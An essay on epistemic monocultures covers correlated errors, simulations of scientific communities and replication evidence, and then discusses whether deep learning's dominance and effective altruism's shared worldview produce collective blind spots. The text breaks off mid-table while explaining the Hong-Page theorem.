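# Epistemic monoculture: how one dominant method or worldview leads a field into shared error

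## What is an epistemic monoculture, and when does it do harm?

An epistemic monoculture is a field or community in which most work rests on one method, paradigm or worldview. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a field sown with one crop is cheaper to tend, but one disease can destroy the whole crop. Researchers who share tools and assumptions run a similar risk. A flaw in what they share puts most of their results in doubt at once, and few of their colleagues work differently enough to notice it.

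Messeri and Crockett (2024) distinguish two kinds of epistemic monoculture in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, a paper about AI tools in science. In a monoculture of knowing, one way of asking questions, and of deciding when an answer is good enough, pushes the others aside. In a monoculture of knowers, one standpoint among researchers, with its values and assumptions, shapes both the questions and the interpretation of the evidence. Their example of the first kind comes from social science. When online studies became popular, questionnaires in which people describe themselves grew more common than measurements of behaviour, because questionnaires are easy to run online. This could happen without anyone deciding that self-description was better evidence. A field can have the first kind without the second, for example if it recruits from every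 country but trains everyone in one technique.

Messeri and Crockett also describe an illusion of exploratory breadth, in which researchers mistake the hypotheses their tools can test for all testable hypotheses. This illusion makes a monoculture hard for the researchers within it to notice.

The dominance of one method or worldview is little evidence of harm by itself. Chemistry, for example, does not need phlogiston theorists for balance. When dominance does harm a field, it makes agreement among the field's members weaker evidence and narrows what they look for.

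### What agreement is worth

Most people treat agreement among experts as evidence, with good reason. If a hundred people estimate a quantity and each errs in a different direction, the errors largely cancel. For this to happen, according to *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014), the judgements must be largely unbiased and independent, conditions that go back to the statistician Francis Galton. Letting people see each other's predictions can be enough to undermine their independence.

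Correlated errors are mistakes that tend to occur together because they share a cause. Their effect on an average is easy to work out. Take n judgements whose errors all have the same variance (a measure of how widely they scatter), and let r be the correlation between any two of those errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The variance of the sum is n individual variances plus n(n − 1) terms for the pairs, each equal to r times the variance. Dividing by n² gives:

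variance of the average = variance × [r + (1 − r)/n]

As n grows, the second term in the bracket shrinks while the first stays the same. We can think of each error as a private part plus a part that everyone shares. Averaging over more errors shrinks the private parts toward zero but leaves the shared part unchanged.

An average of m independent judgements would have a variance of one m-th of the original. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of independent judgements, which is how many fully independent judgements would be as informative as the correlated set:

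effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived limits of this sort in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". For the formula above, the limit is 1/r however many judges are added, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows for panels of AI judges.

If r is 0.3, ten judgements are worth 2.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth about 3.3. Adding 900 more people of the same kind to the hundred cuts the variance of the average by about 2%. Adding one person who is no more accurate than the rest but whose errors are independent of theirs cuts it by about 23%.

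That last figure assumes that the judgements are weighted properly, with the newcomer's carrying nearly a quarter of the total weight and the other hundred sharing the rest. If the community weights all 101 people equally, the improvement drops to about 2%, so a field can include a dissenter and still gain almost nothing.

The value 0.3 is only an illustration, but *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a somewhat higher correlation among nine language models, which made the panel worth about 2.2 independent judges. The formula assumes that every pair of judges is equally correlated. Real fields have schools and cliques, so the formula is at best a rough guide to them.

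A shared bias is worse than correlation. If it shifts every person's estimate by the same amount, the expected squared error of the average is the square of that amount plus the variance given above. Averaging more estimates does not reduce the squared bias. A thousand readings from a scale that adds two kilos will average two kilos too high. The spread of the readings will not reveal the problem, because they can agree closely and all be wrong.

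But people also agree because the truth is plain. A thousand mathematicians would all say that 91 is not prime, since any of them can divide it by 7. The r in the formula is the correlation between errors, not between answers, so unanimity alone doesn't show that r is high. To estimate r, someone needs questions whose answers can be found another way, and then has to check whether people get the same ones wrong. Young fields often have few such questions.

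Repeating an experiment does not correct a shared error if the repetition uses the same method. *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (Devezer, Nardin and colleagues, 2018) simulated a community of scientists searching among 14 candidate statistical models for the one that had generated their data. Some scientists tested small changes to the current consensus, some tested the conditions under which it held, some ignored it and proposed models at random, and some reran the previous experiment with new data and the same method. The community could produce reproducible results and still fail to converge on the true model. A community with all four strategies had the best overall balance between finding the true model early, staying with it and getting reproducible results.

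### How a field gets stuck

So far we have taken the judgements as given. But researchers also choose what to work on, and their choices determine what evidence the field will have next year. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this in papers from 2007 and 2010, using an economists' model of learning in networks.

In one model, a group of doctors can prescribe an old drug that works half the time or a new drug that is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor starts with a random opinion, prescribes the drug she favours, and uses the rules of probability to update her opinion from her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with. In the simulations, the new drug is better and works 50.1% of the time. But the doctors learn about it only while at least one of them prescribes it. An unlucky run of results can persuade all of them to stop prescribing it, and nothing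 they observe afterwards will correct the mistake.

Zollman compared groups in which everyone saw everyone's results with groups in which each doctor saw only those of two neighbours. The well-connected groups settled on a drug sooner, but more often chose the worse one. In the sparse groups, a misleading batch of data reached only a few people, so someone usually kept prescribing the new drug long enough for its advantage to show. Zollman credited transient diversity, a variety of approaches that lasts long enough for the community to find the better one and then gives way to agreement. Diversity can also last too long. Stubborn initial beliefs protected groups much as sparse communication did, but groups with both often had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds.

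Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's model over a much wider range of settings. They found that sparse networks, in which scientists share results with fewer colleagues, have an advantage only when researchers are few, each round brings little data and the rival theories are nearly equal. With ten researchers making 1,000 trials a round, the advantage fell below two percentage points once the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. With a hundred researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the sparse network found the truth in every run and the fully connected one in 99.12% of runs, but the sparse network took about a hundred times as long, averaging 1,977 rounds against 20.

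Rosenstock and colleagues point out that even in the difficult cases, there are better remedies than hiding data. If some researchers keep exploring the less popular option, or the community demands more evidence before dropping a theory, the field will avoid choosing too early while everyone still sees all the results.

The need for transient diversity itself held up in every model they discussed. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends the point to other mechanisms, including individual inertia and noisy communication, and argues that many of them work by keeping a group's options open for longer. But *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* points out that the same mechanisms can delay agreement on a theory that is already successful.

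Peptic ulcer disease, the standard historical example of a harmful epistemic monoculture, is weaker evidence than the literature once assumed. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 subjects, using a method that could not detect the relevant kind. Three decades later Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that a bacterium was the major cause of ulcers, for which they won a Nobel Prize. In the usual account, Palmer's widely read paper had led researchers to abandon the correct hypothesis. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's paper and found that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. Earlier bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, others could not reproduce their results, and treatments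 that reduced stomach acid seemed to work. Gastroenterologists did give up a correct idea too soon, but probably not because too many of them read one paper. Radomski and colleagues suspect that good historical examples of that mechanism will be hard to find.

### When uniformity helps

If diversity is valuable only for a while and only on some problems, it would help to know which problems. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) studies this question with a simulation of research teams that take advice from an AI system. The AI matters less here than the fact that every team receives the same advice, which could also come from a famous textbook or a dominant laboratory.

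Each community had 100 teams, and each team's research strategy consisted of 20 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to adopt a certain assumption or use a certain animal model. The value of each choice depended on several of the others. A team could change only some of the 20 through its own exploration, but it could also copy a more successful neighbour or ask the AI, which advised on ten of the choices. In the basic version, the AI passed on the community's best team's current answers for those ten, regardless of the asking team's other ten choices. The researchers ran each configuration of the simulation 1,000 times and compared the results with communities that had no AI.

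Uniform advice reduced diversity by 25% on average, measured by the number of choices on which any two teams differed during a run. Whether this did harm depended on modularity, the degree to which the problem splits into separate parts. At a modularity of 1, the ten choices the AI covers can be solved separately from the ten it does not. At 0.5, each choice depends as much on choices in the other group as on those in its own.

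| Modularity | Effect of uniform advice on final results |
|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | Gains, most reliably when teams asked for advice at low to moderate rates |
| 0.7 or less | Little benefit at best, and harm when teams asked often |

Diversity fell most on the highly modular problems, the same problems on which the communities did better with the advice. So a loss of diversity cannot be used to measure harm, because sometimes it only means that people have found something good and are using it.

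Fazelpour and colleagues identify two things that went wrong on the other problems. Teams converged early on a strategy that was only the best found so far, and they spent rounds asking for advice that did not fit their circumstances when they could have been exploring. Where teams could explore only 5 of the 20 choices unaided, they kept a small benefit to the end, but in more capable communities, where teams could explore 15, early gains frequently turned into final losses.

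Communities did better with tailored advice, where the AI recommended the single change that would most improve the asking team's own strategy. They gained on tightly connected problems too, and at low rates of use they kept as much diversity as communities without AI, or slightly more. When the AI instead picked at random among the top tenth of teams, it helped only on highly modular problems. The success of tailored advice depends on the generous assumption that the simulated AI knows exactly how well each change would work. Simulated teams also recognise bad advice at once and lose only one round to it, while real researchers may build on it for years.

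### Evidence from published biology

Simulations can show that a mechanism is possible, but the most useful evidence that concentration is associated with error in actual science comes from *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019). The study collected 51,292 published claims that a given drug raises or lowers the activity of a given human gene, and checked them against a large programme of robotic experiments. A claim counted as replicated if the experimental data pointed in the same direction.

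Claims with more support in the literature were more likely to replicate. Those with little support, nearly all of them from a single paper, replicated 19.0% more often than chance would predict, and those with very strong support, from about seven papers on average, replicated 45.5% more often. But two papers on the same claim also agreed more often if they shared an author (98.9% of the time) than if they did not (88.9%).

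Danchev and colleagues compared communities using 2,493 claims that had support from several papers and for which the robots' results held across experimental conditions. They measured how centralised each claim's community was by how unevenly its authors had contributed, so a claim scored high if one investigator appeared on every paper. The odds of replication in the most centralised communities were 0.36 times the odds in the least centralised (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.48). Among claims with many supporting papers, those from decentralised communities had about a 45% higher predicted probability of replicating. A widely supported claim that only a centralised community had studied was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper. This is roughly what one would expect from the formula for correlated judgements.

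The study is observational, so topics that attract one powerful laboratory may differ from other topics in ways the statistics miss. Matching the direction of an effect is a weak test, because a guess would be right half the time. The robots' experiments also all came from a single platform, which has errors of its own. The most relevant limit here is that the score measures how few people did the work, not whether they shared a method. Papers that used more varied methods did replicate more often when Danchev and colleagues considered that factor alone, but in a model with all the factors, centralisation and the amount of support accounted for most of the effect. The study is decent evidence about concentrated authorship in one branch of biomedicine, but weaker evidence about dominant methods in general.

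### Three tests

Sameness in a field also has benefits. Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, argue that as scientists come to share data, methods and collaborators, they become more confident in each other's findings, but those findings become less independent. They add that scientists need to share these things. A researcher who does not understand a colleague's methods, and knows nothing of the colleague's training or reputation, has no basis for trusting the result. Without common standards, researchers in a diverse field could not tell which work was good.

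A charge of harmful monoculture therefore has to pass three tests.

1. Does one approach dominate? Shares of papers, money, staff or training can settle this, provided that people using different names for their work are not doing the same thing underneath, and the reverse.
2. Does the work built on that approach fail together? Agreement is not enough to show it. The evidence has to be about errors, and has to come from cases in which something outside the approach reveals the right answer.
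3. Would another approach catch the failure at an acceptable cost? The alternative must not share the flaw, and what it catches has to be worth the money, the delay and the loss of common standards that come with keeping it alive.

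## Is deep learning's dominance a weakness of AI research?

Deep learning means training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, and today's leading AI systems all depend on it. For most of the field's history, only a minority of researchers worked on it. In the 1950s researchers tried to program logical reasoning with explicit symbols, and in the 1980s they wrote down the rules human experts followed. Neural networks became dominant only in the 2010s. Critics have called the result a monoculture, pointing first to how completely deep learning has taken over.

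### How concentrated the field has become

The best-known measurement of diversity in AI research is now dated, since its data end in August 2020. For *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) collected the 1.84 million papers posted on the preprint site arXiv up to that date and picked out those about AI. They sorted the abstracts into several hundred topics with a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and then measured diversity in three ways. "Balance" is how evenly papers are spread over the topics. The Weitzman measure is how different the topics are from each other, regardless of how many papers each has. The Rao-Stirling measure combines the two.

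The diversity of AI research, as measured by balance and Rao-Stirling, rose strongly after 2012, just as deep learning took off, and stagnated from 2017. The Weitzman measure rose earlier and more smoothly. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with other topic models and other ways of selecting papers, and again found a rise followed by stagnation, or in some versions a decline. These results leave open whether AI research has narrowed. The variety of papers stopped growing even as their number rose rapidly, but it did not collapse.

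They also found that research involving companies was narrower and more influential than other research. In samples of 1,000 papers each from after 2015, company research scored lower on all three measures. It focused more on deep learning, computing hardware, recommendation systems and advertising, and less on symbolic methods, health and ethics. The 15 most active companies contributed to about a quarter of AI papers between 2015 and 2019. The contrast with universities was less clear in a regression on 188 organisations that accounted for their size, where most of the estimated effects of being a company were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations, alongside Google and Microsoft.

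Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, date the turn differently. In 494,311 papers from AI journals and conferences between 1990 and 2021, inequality between topics fell until about 2012 and then rose, which they tentatively attribute to deep learning. Klinger and colleagues saw diversity increasing at that time. Their use of arXiv papers may explain the conflict. Few AI researchers used arXiv before 2012, so some of the growing variety there could reflect new groups starting to post their work.

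More recent data show research on language models growing very quickly. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted topics in 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model", under 4% of the 2022 total. In 2025 there were 3,720 out of 19,800, or nearly a fifth. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise, rose from about 128 in 2022 to about 2,101 in 2025. Paper counts for several older problems in language processing, such as working out which words refer to the same person, stopped growing or fell. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) also reports falling paper counts between 2019 and 2024 for classical machine-learning topics, though papers on training deep networks also declined.

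The newest measurement, from *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers computer science as a whole. It compares the vocabulary of pairs of papers, using 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Computer science papers grew more alike at an almost constant rate, slightly more slowly since 2021, while the similarity of mathematics and physics papers stayed flat. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the convergence to deep learning and generative AI, but some of it may come from standardized formatting. In the biomedical literature, a similar convergence mostly disappeared once they removed standard phrases about licences and authors' contributions. They made no such correction for computer science, where papers have also been adopting a common format.

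All these studies count topics, not methods. Language models and diffusion models are separate topics but both are deep learning, so a conference could look diverse by these measures even if all its papers used deep learning. The record of which systems perform best is more direct evidence about method, and it shows that the critics are right about deep learning's dominance. By 2022 transformers, a type of neural network first designed for translation, held the top positions on the main public tests of language processing, image classification and speech recognition.

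### How a method locks in

A method can dominate because it is better, or because an early lead attracted more users and investment. Klinger and colleagues review the economics of the second process. Developing a technology has high fixed costs, so making the next improvement to an established design is cheaper than building the first working version of a rival. Each new user also gives others a reason to invest in matching skills, software and equipment, which attracts more users.

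Luck with hardware also helped deep learning. Many of its central ideas date from between the 1950s and the 1980s, but they needed more computing power than anyone had. Graphics processors, developed for video games, eventually made them practical. The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls this a "hardware lottery", in which an idea wins partly because it suits the available hardware. Deep learning's success then led investors to fund more of the data and chips it needed, which increased its advantage.

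Individual researchers have little reason to work on alternatives to deep learning. The economist Daron Acemoglu modelled a choice between improving a dominant technology and maintaining an alternative that might be needed later. Everyone would benefit from the alternative, but whoever maintains it gets only a small part of that benefit, so too few people maintain it. A doctoral student who spends five years on an unfashionable method bears the whole risk of failure, and if the method turns out to matter, most of the gains go to other people.

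Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, give examples of lock-in within machine learning. In metric learning, where a program learns to judge how similar two things are, most of a decade's apparent progress disappeared when researchers gave the older methods the same computing power as the new ones. Transformers overtook an older type of network in image recognition, but part of their lead came from engineering tricks that also worked in the older type. Anyone trying to build a serious competitor to neural networks lacks the software, accumulated intuition and colleagues that deep learning researchers have. Fishman and Hancox-Li argue that the only way to find out whether another approach would do better is to invest similar time and energy in it.

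This puts AI researchers in the position of Zollman's doctors, who learn nothing about a drug that none of them prescribes. But the history of deep learning suggests that the remedy could be to keep a few people working on rival methods, which costs far less than matching deep learning's budget. For decades neural networks were themselves the neglected alternative, and a small number of people kept working on them until the hardware was powerful enough. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, whose own work lies outside the mainstream, has said that this history inspires him.

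### What other sciences might lose

Fishman and Hancox-Li's larger argument is that scientists' usual reasons for welcoming unification apply poorly to machine learning, where it means the spread of one architecture (one basic design of network) across every kind of task. Physicists were right to welcome the kinetic theory of gases, which explained several separate laws at once. Unification makes sense where different phenomena have the same underlying nature, but transformers were not modelled on the brain or on anything else in nature. It also makes sense where it explains something or makes a theory simpler. But nobody could yet say why transformers work so well, and a network that handles many tasks is usually more complicated than one that handles a single task. Fishman and Hancox-Li do grant that shared tools help, since a specialist in computer vision can now read a paper on language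 and borrow from it.

Fishman and Hancox-Li set several drawbacks against this benefit. Engineers with an all-purpose model are tempted to skip the experts who know what the data mean. Models become harder to interpret when nobody designs their inputs by hand. The most important drawback here affects other fields. Physicists, biologists, economists and historians take their data-analysis methods from machine learning, and one of the best ways to confirm a finding is triangulation, which means reaching the same answer by several different methods. Triangulation works even when nobody knows which method to trust. If machine-learning researchers stop developing all but one method, other scientists can no longer triangulate. Fishman and Hancox-Li note that this argument holds only if the alternatives are good enough to give meaningful answers.

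The largest study of AI's effect on other sciences bears on this question only indirectly. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences and identified 310,957 that used AI. They represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, drew batches of papers, and measured how far each batch reached from its centre. Batches of AI papers covered a range 4.63% smaller than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI study were also 22% less likely to engage with each other than papers that cited the same non-AI study. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not. Of the explanations for the narrower range that Hao and colleagues checked, the best fit was that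 scientists use AI where data is plentiful.

The 4.63% figure compares papers that use AI with papers that do not. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so the figure does not mean that science as a whole has shrunk by that amount. It is also not specific to deep learning, since support vector machines, an older technique, were among the most common methods in the AI papers. Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish cause and effect, and Bekkerman and colleagues found no narrowing in physics.

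Still, AI-based research does seem to be more concentrated on a few topics. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) reports that in most fields, the share of papers on the five most popular topics is about 20 percentage points higher among AI-based papers than among others. Papers that used other methods were no more concentrated than papers that reported no method, so the difference seems to be related to AI.

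But a narrower range of topics does not by itself mean more error. A thousand scientists working on the same protein may reach the right answer sooner, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping work can help replication. To support Fishman and Hancox-Li's worry, someone would have to show that findings made with deep learning were wrong in the same way and that a different method exposed them, which none of these studies tested.

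### Do the models make the same mistakes?

The evidence on the models' own errors is much better. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 language models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong, so that agreement on correct answers would not count as shared error.

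| Set of questions | Models | Same wrong answer when both erred | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same base architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A user who picks the best model from each of three companies may therefore get less variety than one who picks three mediocre models. Shared errors also matter for AI research, because researchers often use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging weaker models overrated them, since it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

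The random baseline makes the critics' case look stronger than it is. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people who had never met would also choose the same ones. Some of the "errors" also come from flaws in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined more than 12,000 questions and found seven on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same supposedly wrong answer, partly because of flawed questions. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain some of the link between accuracy and shared errors. As a model makes fewer real errors, mistakes in the key account for a larger share of its recorded errors, and every other good model will share those errors.

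These problems probably don't account for the whole effect. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared newer models on 62 questions. Eight of them had very similar patterns of errors, with an average correlation of 0.90, which fell only to 0.84 after adjustment for question difficulty. But some other models did far better on the questions where the two groups differed most. All of them were language models, so those failures are not inherent to the method.

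Forecasting offers a cleaner test in one respect, because predictions can be checked against what happened. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) set out three conditions under which AI could lead human forecasters into the same errors: the models must have systematic biases, different models must share them, and people must absorb them. Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus.

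The first two conditions held. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and the mean correlation between their errors was 0.77. The correlation was 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the formula for correlated judgements, a correlation of 0.77 makes three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

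That correlation is probably inflated, though. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 0 or 1 and is the same for every model. If two people pick random numbers between 40% and 60% for each question, their errors will be almost perfectly correlated, because the outcome affects the errors far more than the guesses do. Spiro compares the models' correlation with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from earlier research on different questions.

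Spiro did not find the third condition. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, human forecasts moved towards what the models would have forecast, but they also moved towards the truth. Once Spiro allowed for that, the models had no detectable influence. The test was weak, with only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. Spiro also compared which subjects people and models were too confident about. The two patterns were already very similar before ChatGPT (a correlation of 0.87 across five subject areas) and were less similar afterwards, although the change could easily be due to chance.

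The early resemblance suggests that the models learned their biases from human writing. If so, the shared cause is the training data more than the method. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Song and others that also supports this explanation. Models from four companies had error correlations above 0.8 in chemistry and physics, which Song's team attributed to the text the models had in common, not their architecture. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) instead identifies the cause as a later stage of training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people prefer. The cause matters for the remedy, because a new architecture trained on the same text might repeat the same mistakes, while an ordinary neural network trained on different data might not.

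A different method can make different errors. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that the errors of logistic regression, a simple statistical technique much older than deep learning, correlated only weakly to moderately with those of other models on the same tables of data. Whether that helps depends on how accurate logistic regression is, because a bad method can easily make errors that are independent of other models' errors.

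### The defence from results

The obvious reply is that deep learning dominates because it works. Researchers tried symbolic reasoning and hand-written rules for decades, and neural networks beat those methods at recognising images, transcribing speech, translating and playing games. A field that still divided its efforts evenly after such results would waste most of them. Fazelpour and colleagues' simulations showed that diversity can fall because a community has found something good. Deep learning is also a broad family of competing methods. Khanbayov and Kurban, for instance, count a growing number of papers on state space models, which process long sequences with less computation than transformers do.

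In a survey for the 2025 presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence. This result counts against the most confident defenders of scaling. It is also awkward for critics of deep learning's dominance, because it shows that researchers shared a method without all believing it was enough. Acemoglu's model would predict this, since people can doubt the dominant technology and still find it in their interest to work on it.

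Mathematical results from late 2026 have made those doubts look much weaker. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) describes an OpenAI system's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard questions. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. In November OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how fast the work of multiplying tables of numbers grows with their size, is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected it to be 2, as Andreas Maier (2026) notes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

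These results show that deep learning can do more than rearrange what people already know, though they do not strictly refute the survey, which asked about general intelligence and about scaling alone. In the matrix case, the human experts shared a mistaken expectation, and a neural network corrected it. So even if such models share errors with each other, they evidently do not share all the errors that people make.

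The two proofs are weaker evidence about the errors that the models do share, because mathematics has an unusually good way to catch errors. Both proofs have versions in Lean, a program that checks each step against fixed logical rules, however persuasive the argument looks. Lean belongs to the symbolic tradition that deep learning pushed aside. If every language model made the same false step, Lean would still reject it, with little effort. The most impressive achievements of the dominant method are therefore also a good reason to keep a different one in use.

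Most answers cannot be checked the way Lean checks a proof. No program can do this for a medical forecast, a reading of a historical document or a claim that an AI system is safe, and many of the techniques that researchers might use to assess an AI system's safety presuppose deep learning. Researchers also learn little from a method's successes about what it misses. To find a blind spot common to all neural networks, they would need problems that some other approach can solve and neural networks cannot. The fewer people who work on other approaches, the fewer such problems anyone will find.

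## Did effective altruism develop shared blind spots?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. Its early causes included preventing malaria, and many members now work on existential risks, which threaten to kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Critics say EA's members overlook the same things because they share a whole worldview, which is a broader charge than the one against deep learning, which concerned a shared method.

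The fullest statement of that charge is *Doing EA Better*, an essay of over 20,000 words that about ten members of the movement posted anonymously on its online forum in January 2023. Most of them worked on existential risk, and they aimed their criticism mainly at that part of the movement. They had written most of the essay before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in a fraud in November 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors.

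### The argument of "Doing EA Better"

The argument starts with hiring and funding, where EA organisations favour people who are "value-aligned". In practice, the argument goes, this means accepting a set of views that includes utilitarianism, longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority), the habit of putting probabilities on one's beliefs, and a formula that ranks causes by importance, tractability and neglect. Someone could want to do the most good and reject nearly all of this, though "value-aligned" sounds as if it only requires caring about doing good.

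The people who pass this filter also tend to have similar backgrounds. In the paper's caricature, a typical member is a white man in his twenties or thirties from a well-off Western family who studied philosophy, mathematics, computer science or economics at an elite university. New members read the same few writers, chiefly William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Nick Bostrom. They often accept a prominent member's blog post as settling a question that specialists still dispute.

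Criticism could correct the resulting errors, but the authors think the movement welcomes only some of it. Members are happy to hear that they should rate a programme 12% higher, but much less happy to hear that the package is wrong or that a leader has misused power. Most EA work depends on grants from a few closely connected funders, above all Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. A researcher who expects word of her dissent to spread among them has a reason to keep quiet, even if every funder sincerely promises to tolerate it.

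The package also favours one way of making decisions. Members estimate an action's expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. This works well for malaria, where trials supply the probabilities. For existential risks, the probabilities are mostly guesses. Members are supposed to correct their guesses with Bayes' theorem, which can be written as:

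odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. When the evidence barely favours either side, the ratio is close to 1 and people's estimates of the claim's probability hardly change. If they took their initial estimates from the same few books, agreement among a hundred of them provides little more evidence than one of those books.

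This is why the authors consider existential risk the worst place for uniformity. A charity that hands out useless bed nets can discover its mistake by counting malaria cases, but people who misjudge the risk of extinction may never see evidence of their error. They recommend borrowing from specialists in disasters and long-range planning, who look for plans that would work tolerably in many possible futures. These specialists also try to make people less vulnerable to hazards in general, whereas EA researchers tend to estimate the odds of each hazard separately.

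Much of this had been said before. Zoe Cremer had argued in *Objections to Value-Alignment Among Effective Altruists* that intellectual homogeneity is efficient in the short term but counterproductive in the long term. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised what they called the techno-utopian approach to existential risk, which focuses on preventing the loss of a vast, technologically advanced future. They reported losing friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. *Doing EA Better* adds that several senior figures tried to stop its publication, largely for fear of offending funders. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer quotes a private message from a member who believed that about ten people controlled nearly all of the movement's resources.

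### How uniform is the movement?

The demographic part of the charge is mostly right. Surveys have repeatedly found that most respondents are white, male and young. The caricature is less accurate about politics. It portrays the typical member as a centrist, but over 60% of respondents to a 2018 survey leaned left. These figures don't measure how many members accept the package.

A survey taken after the FTX collapse suggests that many effective altruists have doubts about at least part of the movement. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, the main sources of dissatisfaction included disagreement over which causes to prioritize and too much emphasis on AI and existential risk. This is evidence against the view that members think alike, though perhaps not strong evidence against shared blind spots in funding. If a handful of grantmakers share one outlook, disagreement among thousands of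 members will have little effect on what gets funded.

Whether people suffer for dissenting is harder to establish. John Halstead, who has written on climate change for the movement, posted a long reply under the essay. He and a colleague had argued that EA had spent most of its money badly, and he said that the movement rewarded him for it. He also pointed to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who benefited from criticising EA views on economic growth while still a teenager. The essayists answered that Halstead's standing and broadly orthodox views made his criticism easier to accept, and that there are few examples of frightened critics because they tend to stay silent.

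That answer could be true, but it means that a lack of examples can never count against the authors. The essay's reception is some evidence for Halstead. *Community epistemic health*, a forum page that lists posts on the subject, shows the essay with 270 points and 384 comments. The forum gives some established users up to 16 times the voting power of others, so they could have buried the essay. But upvoting is free, so votes are weaker evidence than grants would be. Better evidence would come from comparing the success of grant applications from public critics with that of equally qualified applicants who had kept quiet. Neither side had such data.

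### Does diversity make groups wiser?

*Doing EA Better* draws on research on collective intelligence, the study of how well groups solve problems together. Its two main references are a popular book by the neuroscientist Hannah Critchlow and a review by Yang and Sandberg (2022), *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*. The review includes a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability".

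The Hong-Page theorem concerns problem-solvers who take turns improving a solution until none of them can improve it further. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, lists its assumptions. All the solvers agree on how good each solution is, exactly one solution is best, and no solver ever makes a solution worse. Every solver fails to reach the best solution from some starting points, but for every solution except the best, the pool contains someone who can improve it. One solver is better on average than all the others, and the pool contains unlimited identical copies of each. Under these assumptions, if the pool and the groups are large enough, a group picked at random will outperform a group of the individually best solvers with probability 1.

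The proof relies heavily on copies of solvers. In a large enough pool, the "best" group consists entirely of copies of the single best solver, so it gets stuck wherever that solver does, while a large random group almost certainly contains every type of solver.

Romaniega gives an example with four possible solutions and three solvers. Each entry shows where a solver ends up from a given start.

| Start (value) | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
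|---|---|---|---|
| a (0.25) | b | a | b |
| b (0.50) | b | c | b |
| c (0.75) | d | c | c |
| d (1.00) | d | d | d |

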